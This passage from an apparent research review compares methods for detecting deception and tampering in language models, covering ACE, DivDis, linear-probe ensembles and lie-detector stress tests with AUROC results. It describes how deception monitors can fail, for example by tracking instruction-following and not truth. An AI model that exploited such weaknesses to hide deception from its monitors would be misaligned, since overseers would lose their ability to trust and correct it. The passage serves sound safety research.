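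The true outcome was also easy to extract in the tampering datasets used with ACE. Probes trained with the true labels did very well on both datasets in 2023, so heads that predicted the true outcome well existed. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B had to judge maths solutions without writing out any reasoning, and its activations may contain less information about which solution is correct.

### Larger models and deployed monitors

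No preprint testing ACE, DivDis or a similar method on larger language models seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the direct evidence on a safety task comes from models of 350 million and about a billion parameters. That study's learning rates (0.00002 and 0.000003) are typical of fine-tuning a whole language model, so it may not have tested probes on fixed activations. It is also unclear whether any deployed monitor uses these methods.

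In the latest work on deception, ensemble members are not trained to differ. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses an ensemble of six linear probes, each reading a different layer of a frozen language model. Each probe is fitted independently with the ordinary logistic loss, so the probes have different inputs, but the loss has no term for making their predictions differ.

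Other recent studies deal with spurious features by adding labelled examples that break the correlation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that some earlier lie detectors seem to track whether the model is following instructions instead of whether its answer is true. On a test where the model plays a character with false beliefs, most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. A new probe, trained on examples where truth and instructions conflict, reached 0.976 and had a perfect AUROC on three datasets built to expose spurious features. The earlier probes' failures also appeared on Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, often more severely than on Llama.

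In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes for Gemma 3 on text in several writing styles. On styles not used in training, the mean AUROC was 0.979 to 0.983 with the 4B and 27B models. Probes trained on ordinary data had done worse on larger models, which Kumar attributes to the data's narrow range of styles rather than to model size.

Probes can also score higher on larger models. The best of Bajwa and Poesio's probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.706 on a dataset of role-played deception, while an earlier probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 0.964 on the 70B version of Llama 3.3. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that scale may explain the gap, but their training data were also unusual. The honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, so the probes saw no examples of deception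 in the wording of an answer. On another dataset with identical answers in both classes, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. Results on small models therefore cannot be used to predict whether ACE would do better or worse on large ones.

When a developer can name the spurious feature and write examples without it, adding labelled counterexamples is simpler than training heads to disagree. ACE and DivDis are meant for features that nobody has thought of, but none of the tests on safety tasks covers that case, because the researchers chose or built every competing feature in advance.
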